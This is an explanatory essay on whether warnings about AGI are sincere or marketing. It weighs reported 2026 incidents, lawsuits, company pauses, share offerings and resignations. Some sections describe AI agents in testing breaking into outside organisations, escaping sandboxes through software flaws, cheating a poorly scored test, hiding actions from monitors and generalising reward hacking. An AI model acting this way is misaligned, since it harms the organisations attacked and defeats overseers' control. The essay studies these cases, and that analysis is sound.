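In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026), he called the Hugging Face breach "completely foreseeable" and blamed OpenAI for using a faulty environment, without proper supervision, to test models it knew were dangerous. Hugging Face chose not to sue. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* says Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public and breaking the state's unfair competition law. These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards.

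### Did the companies want the publicity?

The victims and a national government have confirmed the main events, so it isn't plausible that OpenAI invented them. A more careful sceptic might say that the events were real but convenient for OpenAI, because they made its models look formidable.

OpenAI's conduct doesn't look much like a publicity campaign. According to SGGP, the California lawsuit alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, and had made only 27 of them public. If that is true, OpenAI passed up most of its chances to publicize the danger. It also stayed silent for a month and then sent a message to a general inbox, which a company seeking publicity would be unlikely to do. The incidents led to a lawsuit against OpenAI, hostile hearings and pauses in training. OpenAI may still have gained some prestige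 from them, but there is little sign that it sought any.

### Warning shot or badly configured test?

People who examined these incidents closely have found them alarming. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. In that attack, hundreds of agents worked together against their operators' wishes to get something useful for a narrow task. In Australia, an agent treated a refusal as an obstacle, and the people responsible for it took two months to find out. Both incidents resemble the theoretical prediction that a system may take harmful steps because they serve its task, and that people may fail to notice in time.

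The other reading is that OpenAI should have expected this behaviour because it gave hacking agents a badly designed test and weak containment. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, examined the July test's scoring with two colleagues. Financiarul reports that they concluded an agent that could not answer a question got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught trying to cheat. Knox thinks this was probably one cause of the behaviour.

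A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an honest failure earns nothing, the test catches cheats with probability *p*, and a caught cheat loses *c* points:

average score from cheating = (1 − *p*) − *p* × *c*

If the test catches 90% of cheating attempts but the penalty for being caught, *c*, is zero, cheating still earns 0.1 points on average. That is more than giving up earns, so training that rewards the higher score would teach an agent to cheat. If being caught loses one point, the average falls to −0.8, and the same training would teach the agent to give up.

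Knox's explanation is probably right as far as it goes, and it accounts for the agents' behavior without a hidden wish for power. But it doesn't refute the alarmed reading, because the theoretical argument was always about people giving a capable system a slightly wrong objective, as in Wiener's example of a badly configured bottle factory.

The readings differ more over how easy the problem is to fix. If each incident comes from one faulty test, engineers can add a penalty and close the gap in the network. Financiarul gives two reasons to doubt that these fixes will be enough. First, companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to monitor them, so nobody can check every one for loopholes. Second, Anthropic found that a model it had repeatedly rewarded for exploiting known loopholes was more likely to break rules in new simulations. In one of them,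 the model attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. A fault in one exercise can therefore affect how a model behaves elsewhere.

The Medicare case is harder to attribute to a hacking test, because the agent was looking up health spending. The agent was still a model in training, though, and the New South Wales case suggests that better monitoring would have caught it sooner. So ordinary security measures help, but it is unclear whether they will keep working as the agents improve.

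None of this shows that extinction is near. Agents that copy five datasets and some health statistics to finish a task are a long way from agents that could take power from everyone and keep it. But the incidents are good reason to abandon the belief that AI agents would never attack real organisations unless told to. Readers who already expected such attacks learn less, mainly that companies' safeguards were worse than they should have been.

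A deeper investigation could help decide between the two readings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outside researchers would need, including full transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves. The researchers could then put the same models into similar tests with better scoring. If the attacks stopped, that would support the view that the test was to blame. If the models still broke out, or if researchers had to remove large parts of the training to stop them, the alarmed reading would be much stronger.

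## Who gains from warnings about AGI, and who gains from dismissing them

A critic can accept that AI agents broke into Hugging Face and still think that talk of AGI and extinction spreads mainly because people gain from it. Such talk could make a product sound powerful, make investors fear missing out, lead to rules that burden rivals, draw attention away from present harms, or help somebody sell protection. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because the effects benefit different people, and a company that gains from one may lose from another.

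### Danger as proof of power

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who also invests in AI start-ups, writes in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that if a technology could destroy the world, "it has to be worth a lot". He thinks a few entrepreneurs have used this reasoning to attract investors, though he doesn't name them. Other people may escalate their warnings without planning to. They give a mild warning, enjoy the attention, give a stronger one, and then feel obliged to stay consistent. Ng concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess.

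In *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, an extract from their book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna call claims about conscious machines "a tactic to sell you on AI". They cite the $41.5 billion in venture-capital deals for generative AI companies in 2023. That much money is a strong incentive to exaggerate, but the figure doesn't show how much of it came because of fear and how much because of ChatGPT's popularity.

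A warning can also help sell a product even when the person giving it dislikes the company. Lee Vinsel, whom Vice introduces as a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, calls this criti-hype. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, repeats an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg wants investors to believe that Meta is amazingly good at making people buy things, an ability Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta can control people's minds supports the claim Zuckerberg wants investors to believe.

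Gary Marcus thinks something similar happened with AGI. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he accepts that most of those who warned meant well. But he argues that by insisting language models would soon change the world, they gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and persuaded the White House that the technology was vital to the nation's survival. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that fear of extinction also encourages an arms race, because a government that believes in such a powerful tool will want it before China has it.

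Some of the people most worried about AI also funded its development. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has warned about extinction for years, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. They hoped that careful people would build the technology first. Their funding supports Marcus's claim that fear of AI helped build the AI companies, but not the idea that the fear was a pretence, because they spent money because of it.

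If danger impressed investors in general, companies listed on the stock market should mention it in the documents that investors read. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies, including an annual report from each, for any acknowledgement of 24 risks from AI. Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of the thirteen acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system might act against human goals.

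Companies usually have a legal reason to list risks generously, since shareholders can sue over hidden risks. Their silence about misalignment is therefore hard to explain if directors think mentioning it raises the share price. The sample did not include OpenAI and Anthropic, the firms critics mostly have in mind, because they were not publicly traded.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs and often stay on the subject. OpenAI said it would not release the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or write spam. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

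The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson treats this as an early case of using fear to sell. In The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, she writes that OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 and the only result was greater curiosity about what the company was building. The timing fits her suspicion, since OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

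The remaining arguments that OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was marketing are weak. OpenAI had no GPT-2 product to sell and gave the model away within nine months. Microsoft had the expertise to judge the technology without relying on headlines. The warning also wasn't about AGI or extinction, although newspapers made it sound as if it was.

OpenAI seems to have overestimated both the danger of GPT-2 and its ability to contain it. In August 2019 two young researchers published their own model of the same size, which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing. Anyone determined to misuse GPT-2 could have built one too. But the nine-month delay did the public little harm, and OpenAI could not have known beforehand how many people would misuse the model. The precaution was mistaken and brought OpenAI a lot of publicity, but that doesn't show that OpenAI invented the danger to get it.

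### Claude Mythos and "fear-based marketing"

Anthropic repeated the pattern in April 2026 with a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model had found previously unknown flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software, and was too dangerous to release to the public. It gave access to about 40 organisations, including Apple and Amazon. Some joined Project Glasswing, whose members share what they learn from testing the model.

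Olson notes that a slick video accompanied the announcement and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. She also cites research going back to the 1940s, which found that admitting an argument's weaknesses can make it more persuasive, especially to sceptics. But she grants that outsiders who hadn't seen the model could hardly judge whether Anthropic was scaremongering.

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on the Core Memory podcast about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He compared it to selling bomb shelters. The comparison describes the incentive well, because a company that builds a hacking tool and then sells protection against hacking can profit from both.

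Altman's own company was doing something similar. A week before his remark, OpenAI had announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It would give the model only to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. On 7 May it announced a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for people who defend critical infrastructure.

Anthropic withheld the whole model, while OpenAI released the ordinary GPT-5.5 to everyone with filters that block dangerous requests and restricted only the version with fewer filters. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained the restricted version mainly to refuse less, not to be better at hacking. Altman could therefore say that OpenAI never told the public its model was too dangerous to release. But OpenAI would have had no reason to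 vet anyone if it thought the model's hacking ability was harmless.

An independent test supports Anthropic's claim about what Mythos could do. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Mythos completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack in three of ten runs. No earlier model had completed it. GPT-5.5 later completed it in two of ten runs, but ten runs each are too few to tell which model is better.

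So Anthropic was probably not exaggerating the model's ability. It is less clear whether Anthropic needed to withhold the model, because OpenAI put a similarly capable one on general sale within weeks. Either OpenAI's filters were good enough and Anthropic was too cautious, or OpenAI took a risk that Anthropic was unwilling to take.

Fear wasn't reliably good for sales, either. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that by June, American export controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI went ahead with an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. On CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, OpenAI's model scored 85.6% and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Nobody explained why the government treated the two companies differently. After two weeks, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly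 100 companies and federal agencies. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that it also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to around 20 approved organisations.

These restrictions show that a company which convinces people its product is dangerous can lose control of who is allowed to buy it. They aren't evidence of what Anthropic intended in April, since it may not have foreseen them.

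### Rules that burden rivals

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $10 million. The large company might welcome the law even if it did nothing for safety.

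Ng says that companies training large models have pushed governments to put regulatory burdens on competitors, including those that publish open models. The best-known example is probably Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, in which he proposed requiring a licence to develop the most capable models. OpenAI led the field at the time and could easily have afforded one.

The leading AI companies' later conduct fits the theory of regulatory capture less well. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train, so almost every start-up would have been exempt. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. If the companies had wanted safety law to hold back small rivals, they would probably have asked for a lower threshold instead of fighting the bill. They may support regulation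 in general but oppose most specific proposals, which would be hypocritical but would not amount to regulatory capture.

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot take them back or see what people do with them. A rule that developers must be able to switch off a dangerous model would be a moderate expense for OpenAI but may be impossible for such a company to obey. Ng, who says he strongly favours open source, is right that rules like this would favour closed companies, whether or not anyone intended that. The danger they address might still be real.

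### Drawing attention away from present harms

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI executives found a new method, which leaves the evidence of harm undisputed. They point to a much larger future harm, which makes the present one look small, and suggest that only they can prevent it.

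He notes that the executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause did not pause. At the time, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. By September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the industry's words about extinction and praising voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He thinks the executives probably didn't conspire but saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

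The order of events is suggestive, but other things also changed in 2023, including a growing fear that Europe would fall behind the United States. The final Act also kept its rules on discrimination and added duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so if executives talked about catastrophe to avoid regulation, they got more of it in that respect.

The documents that Saeri and colleagues studied don't fit the theory either. Of the top 100 companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, more than acknowledged any other, while 2% acknowledged misalignment. A company trying to hide biased software behind stories of rogue machines would acknowledge misalignment more readily than discrimination. The strategy may be different in speeches and open letters than in annual reports, though, and it would take experiments to test whether such warnings make the public care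 less about present harms.

### Promises too distant to check

Ordinary hype makes investors believe that an opportunity is about to disappear, so they commit money before examining it. The hype ends when the product disappoints. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that AGI has escaped this cycle. He defines "deep hype" as promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, which keep attracting money and belief because nobody can check them now.

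AGI's promoters also benefit from how vaguely it is defined. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts it with a narrowly defined technology such as insulin, for which failure is obvious and hard to recover from. AGI might cure cancer, run companies or end humanity, so investors, scientists and governments can each find something in it that matters to them. If one use disappoints, its promoters can move to another.

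Such promises are especially valuable for raising venture capital, because venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and a few to more than cover the losses. An investor who puts in $1 billion for a 2% chance of $100 billion has made a good bet on average, since the expected return is $2 billion. If the imagined prize is $1 trillion, a 0.2% chance gives the same expected return. A founder whose success looks unlikely can therefore still attract investors by promising a bigger prize.

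Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review has likened belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, partly because believers set a new date each time a predicted one passes without AGI.

This is a fair description of a promise with no date. But the AI Now Institute complains that companies constantly say AGI is months or weeks away, which is the opposite of deep hype. The two complaints are consistent only if the same people keep postponing their dates, as Elon Musk has done with his missions to Mars, so a critic has to check each forecaster's record. The charge doesn't apply to the *AI 2027* forecasters, who publicly graded their own dated predictions. Belsunces Gonçalves's paper is theoretical and draws on a selection of statements by AGI's leading promoters, so it can't show how common undated promises are.

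### Preparation as a product

Professional futurists have a financial interest in uncertainty. In an essay for UnHerd, Whatley and Agar (2025) describe consultants who make good money selling "strategic foresight" to anxious businesses. Clients need not pay for an admission of ignorance, so futurists do better if their guesses sound like knowledge. The essay's main example is the Future Today Institute, a consultancy whose 2022 report predicted, without giving a date, that synthetic biology would make ageing treatable. When Whatley and Agar asked for earlier reports to check the firm's past predictions, a spokesperson said it no longer kept them available.

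That prediction was optimistic, as is much of what futurists sell. A consultant can charge a bank for advice on the opportunities of AI at least as easily as for advice on extinction, which a bank can do little about. Whatley and Agar give no figures for futurists' income from AGI. Their essay also draws on their own book, *How to Think About Progress*, which is sceptical of such forecasts, so people on both sides have books to sell.

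Large companies don't appear to be preparing for AGI, at least in public. Saeri and colleagues found that 32% of the 100 largest listed companies acknowledged no AI risk. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000, give or take eight points, acknowledged none, and that 0.2% acknowledged misalignment.

| Risk acknowledged | Share of the 100 largest companies |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
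| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% |
| Misalignment | 2% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |

A chief executive reading this table would be much more likely to order a security review than a plan for superintelligence. If people are selling preparation for AGI, their customers are probably charitable foundations and governments rather than ordinary businesses. This evidence is limited, because companies can buy advice without announcing it, and Saeri and colleagues collected most of the documents before Mythos and the Hugging Face attack.

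Ng points out that people who persuade lawmakers to impose safety requirements can have a conflict of interest if they also own a business that helps companies comply. He accuses a prominent backer of SB 1047 of this.

### The year 2000 problem

Preparing for a technical danger has been a large business before. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900 and might miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. Consultants earned a great deal finding and fixing this code. In 1999 the US Department of Commerce put the total cost to the country at about $100 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about why.

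Sceptics, such as the Australian economist John Quiggin, point out that countries and small businesses that had done much less to prepare also had few problems. Defenders reply that latecomers benefited from others' work, because when a supplier repaired its software, all its customers got the repair. At least some of the danger was real. In early 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them an incorrect estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

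Y2K consultants had good reason to exaggerate, and some surely did, but the programs did store years as two digits. Engineers could check this without trusting anyone who sold repairs. They set the clock on a test machine forward to 2000 and watched what happened.

Nobody can test preparations for AGI the way programmers tested Y2K fixes, by setting a computer's clock forward. Buyers don't know when AGI will arrive, what form the danger will take, or whether the remedy works, which makes it much easier to sell them something useless. If a catastrophe never happens, it will also be harder than it was in 2000 to tell whether the preparation prevented it or there was never anything to prevent.

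### Who gains from reassurance

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train large AI models, has as much to lose from alarm about AGI as any company. Its market value rose from about $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. A pause in training would cut its sales, and export controls limit where it can sell. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about AI and that it was "no different than how microwaves work".

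Meta has published many of its models and would suffer under rules against doing so. In 2016 Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. This is unusually direct evidence that he had an interest in playing down the danger, though he may also have thought that Musk was wrong.

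Investors can also gain from reassurance. In a 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", although Bender and Hanna list him among those who think AGI could end humanity if people develop it badly. His firm owns shares in many AI companies, and strict regulation would make those shares worth less.

Altman sounded less worried about extinction as OpenAI grew. In 2015, before the company existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In late 2023 he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. If fear raised a company's value, he would have had more reason to spread it in 2024, when OpenAI was worth far more. A cynic can answer that fear helped OpenAI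 attract its first donors and researchers, and that reassurance served it better once it had customers and regulators, but Altman may also have changed his mind.

| Group | Possible gain from alarm | Possible gain from calm |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | An image of power; rules that burden rivals | Trust from customers; freedom to release models |
| Chip makers | Orders from governments that fear losing a race | No pauses or export controls |
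| Venture investors | Higher prices for the companies they own | Light regulation |
| Open-model companies | Very little | Freedom to publish weights |
| Safety organisations | Donations and influence | Very little |
| Authors and speakers | Books and talks about the danger | Books and talks about the hype |

Safety organisations have the most obvious interest in raising alarm, since a charity that fights a danger would find it hard to announce that the danger had passed. Some of them are well funded. Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety in early 2025. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the March 2023 letter. These are large sums for charities, but even Buterin's gift is less than a sixtieth of the $41.5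 billion in venture deals that Bender and Hanna cite for a single year.

AI companies and investors also fund both sides of the political debate over regulation. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million, although it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

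Anthropic's gift fits the suspicion that at least one leading company wants rules, either because it believes in them or because they would give it an advantage. The larger fund opposes strict rules, and its backers include the president of the company that critics most often accuse of selling fear.

### How much to discount an interested warning

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is real. A founder who profits from alarm would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. An academic with nothing to gain is more reluctant to speak and more discriminating, and would warn with probability 0.6 if it were real and 0.1 if it were not. After the founder's warning, the listener should put the chance of danger at:

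(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

After the academic's, it should be:

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

The founder's interest makes his warning much weaker, but the listener should still be slightly more worried than before.

The same method works for people who gain from dismissing the danger. Suppose a chip maker would warn about AGI with probability 0.2 if the danger were real and 0.02 if it were not. If he says there is nothing to worry about, a listener's estimate that the danger is real should fall only from 20% to about 17%, since he would probably have said so even if it were real. If he warns about it, the estimate should rise from 20% to about 71%.

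As with the mailing-list forecasts, agreement among founders is weaker evidence if their views come from the same source. Three founders who reached their views independently would raise the estimate to about 46%, but three who got the idea from the same book might leave it close to 27%.

All these probabilities are invented. One way to estimate them better for a real founder is to look at what he does when a warning would lose him money or his job.

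## What those who warn have done when it cost them

Marketers will say a lot to sell a product, but few would give up their salaries to do it. Economists call an act a costly signal if someone who did not mean what they said would lose too much by doing it. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. Even a course that teaches nothing useful can show that a graduate is able, if less able people would find it too hard to finish.

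Resignations can be treated in the same way. Let *G* be what someone gains by resigning with a public warning, such as attention and speaking fees, and let *L* be the pay and shares they lose. A marketer resigns only if *G* is greater than *L*. A sincere person also values no longer taking part in something dangerous, and *R* is what that is worth to them. Resigning separates the two only when:

*G* < *L* < *G* + *R*

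Suppose an employee would lose $1 million by leaving and would earn $200,000 from talks about leaving. Someone who warned only for money would stay, but someone who valued a clear conscience at $2 million would leave. If leaving also brought a $3 million book deal, both would leave, and we could not tell from the resignation what either believed.

### People who warned early or resigned

In 1947, before there was an AI industry, Norbert Wiener published an open letter in The Atlantic refusing to give a missile researcher a copy of his work. He also turned away from military money on principle, which was a sacrifice when the military funded much of American science. The letter was about weapons rather than machines that learn, but it makes it harder to believe that he later warned about those machines for profit.

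Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom also warned about AGI when no company had anything like it to sell. But an early warning proves little by itself, since Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence a grave threat in early 2015 and helped found OpenAI that December.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. He was 75, had sold his start-up to Google ten years earlier, and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. He therefore gave up much less by leaving than a researcher of 30 would have. He still had a reputation to lose, and he told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work.

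Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, took a larger financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. According to the New York Times, his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it, and he kept the shares. His refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere, because he expected to lose them when he refused.

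Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios he had given up his shares, which would have begun to vest after six months. Press accounts don't say what the shares were worth, and most of the story comes from Coxon himself. But a marketer would probably have waited, since two more months would have given him some of the shares and he could have published the same warning in November, when Anthropic was selling stock and reporters were paying close attention.

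He might have had other reasons for leaving, such as disliking the job. He may also benefit from his fame, since his post drew more than 115 million views within days. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and his post accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. If it had led governments to halt AI development, he would have lost money on those shares too.

Coxon also admitted things that made his story less dramatic. He said he had not seen Anthropic sacrifice safety to beat its rivals and that the industry sometimes exaggerates its fear of China, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. In his post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to seem reasonable in the press but are more frightened in private.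 This is one man's account of private conversations, but if he is right, they are understating their fear in public, whereas the marketing claim predicts that they would exaggerate it.

Few of his colleagues have followed him. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes him as one of the first people to leave Anthropic over the dangers of AI. He had moved there from OpenAI that year because of Anthropic's reputation for caution.

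Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet for superintelligence. The admission was awkward for a company about to sell shares, but Hubinger kept his job, so he may have lost very little by making it.

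Signing a letter usually carries even less risk. In July 2026, AI company employees published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his own essay almost the same title. An Anthropic employee who signed the letter was therefore probably not risking much.

### Pauses and a model that OpenAI held back

Companies can also act on their warnings at their own expense, by delaying work that would earn them money. Several did so in the summer and autumn of 2026.

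| Act | Length of delay | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses one kind of training for its latest models, August | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| Anthropic suspends its riskier training exercises, August | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | 11 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Two to seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra | The Wall Street Journal |

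In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for its August pause. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the pause.

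The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws, and it resumed training on 1 October.

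OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, about 3% of a year, whereas Amodei argues in an essay quoted in Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. The pause probably cost OpenAI little revenue, because customers could keep using its released products. OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed training, which let people believe for three weeks that the pause was continuing.

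METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

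The pauses suggest that OpenAI took the escapes seriously, but they are weak evidence of whether its leaders fear extinction. A chemical company that shuts a plant after a leak may only want to avoid another leak. OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set, and customers don't want an agent that does things they haven't authorised.

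In September, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. So a company can delay a model even when its chief executive rejects the call for a general slowdown.

### Why worried companies keep building

Many people respond to these warnings by asking why anyone who believed them would keep building AI. Coxon answers that people at Anthropic understand the danger but think they have to get there first because nobody else will act responsibly.

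An invented example shows when that reasoning holds. Suppose one of two companies is more careful than the other. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If both stop for two years to work on safety, it falls to 10%. If only the careful company stops, it rises to 22%, because the less careful one then leads. A founder of the careful company who believed these figures would keep racing but also welcome a binding agreement for both to stop.

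But the argument depends on the 22%. If the true figure were 19%, stopping alone would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. With eight billion lives at risk, that would save 80 million on average, and a founder who cared about them should stop even if it ruined him. Nobody can measure the difference between 19% and 22%, and he stands to make a fortune if he believes the higher figure. He could sincerely believe in the danger and still deceive himself about whether stopping would reduce it.

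Anthropic once pledged to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its safety policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change fits the reasoning in the example, but also the behaviour of a company that made a promise when it was easy to keep and withdrew it when it might become hard to keep. Either way, it is a reason to give less weight to Anthropic's later promises.

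Anthropic did make an expensive choice that same month when it refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September.

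Court records confirm that dispute, so the evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's account. The refusal may have won the company some admirers, but a firm interested only in sales would probably not have fought one of the world's largest customers. It is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept losses on principle, though the principle here concerned misuse by governments rather than machines escaping human control.

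In his September essay, Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised to do the same. Coordination would require a greater sacrifice, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share-offering documents that it will not slow down alone. In his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

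An agreement could help if it bound everyone. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Meta and Nvidia signed it as readily as Anthropic did, so a signature doesn't help us tell who fears AI.

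Jensen Huang of Nvidia was more scornful of the warnings than Zuckerberg. At a technology conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang's complaint was about who would control AI, and it does not answer the argument that AI is dangerous. Nvidia nevertheless bought shares in Anthropic in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The article also mentions Huang's exit from Nvidia.

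### Selling shares in a dangerous company

Critics have good reason to suspect the timing. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent regulators confidential draft documents for a share offering. Amodei called for a slowdown three months later, and the company listed on 19 November. He and his six co-founders owned about 10% of it, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

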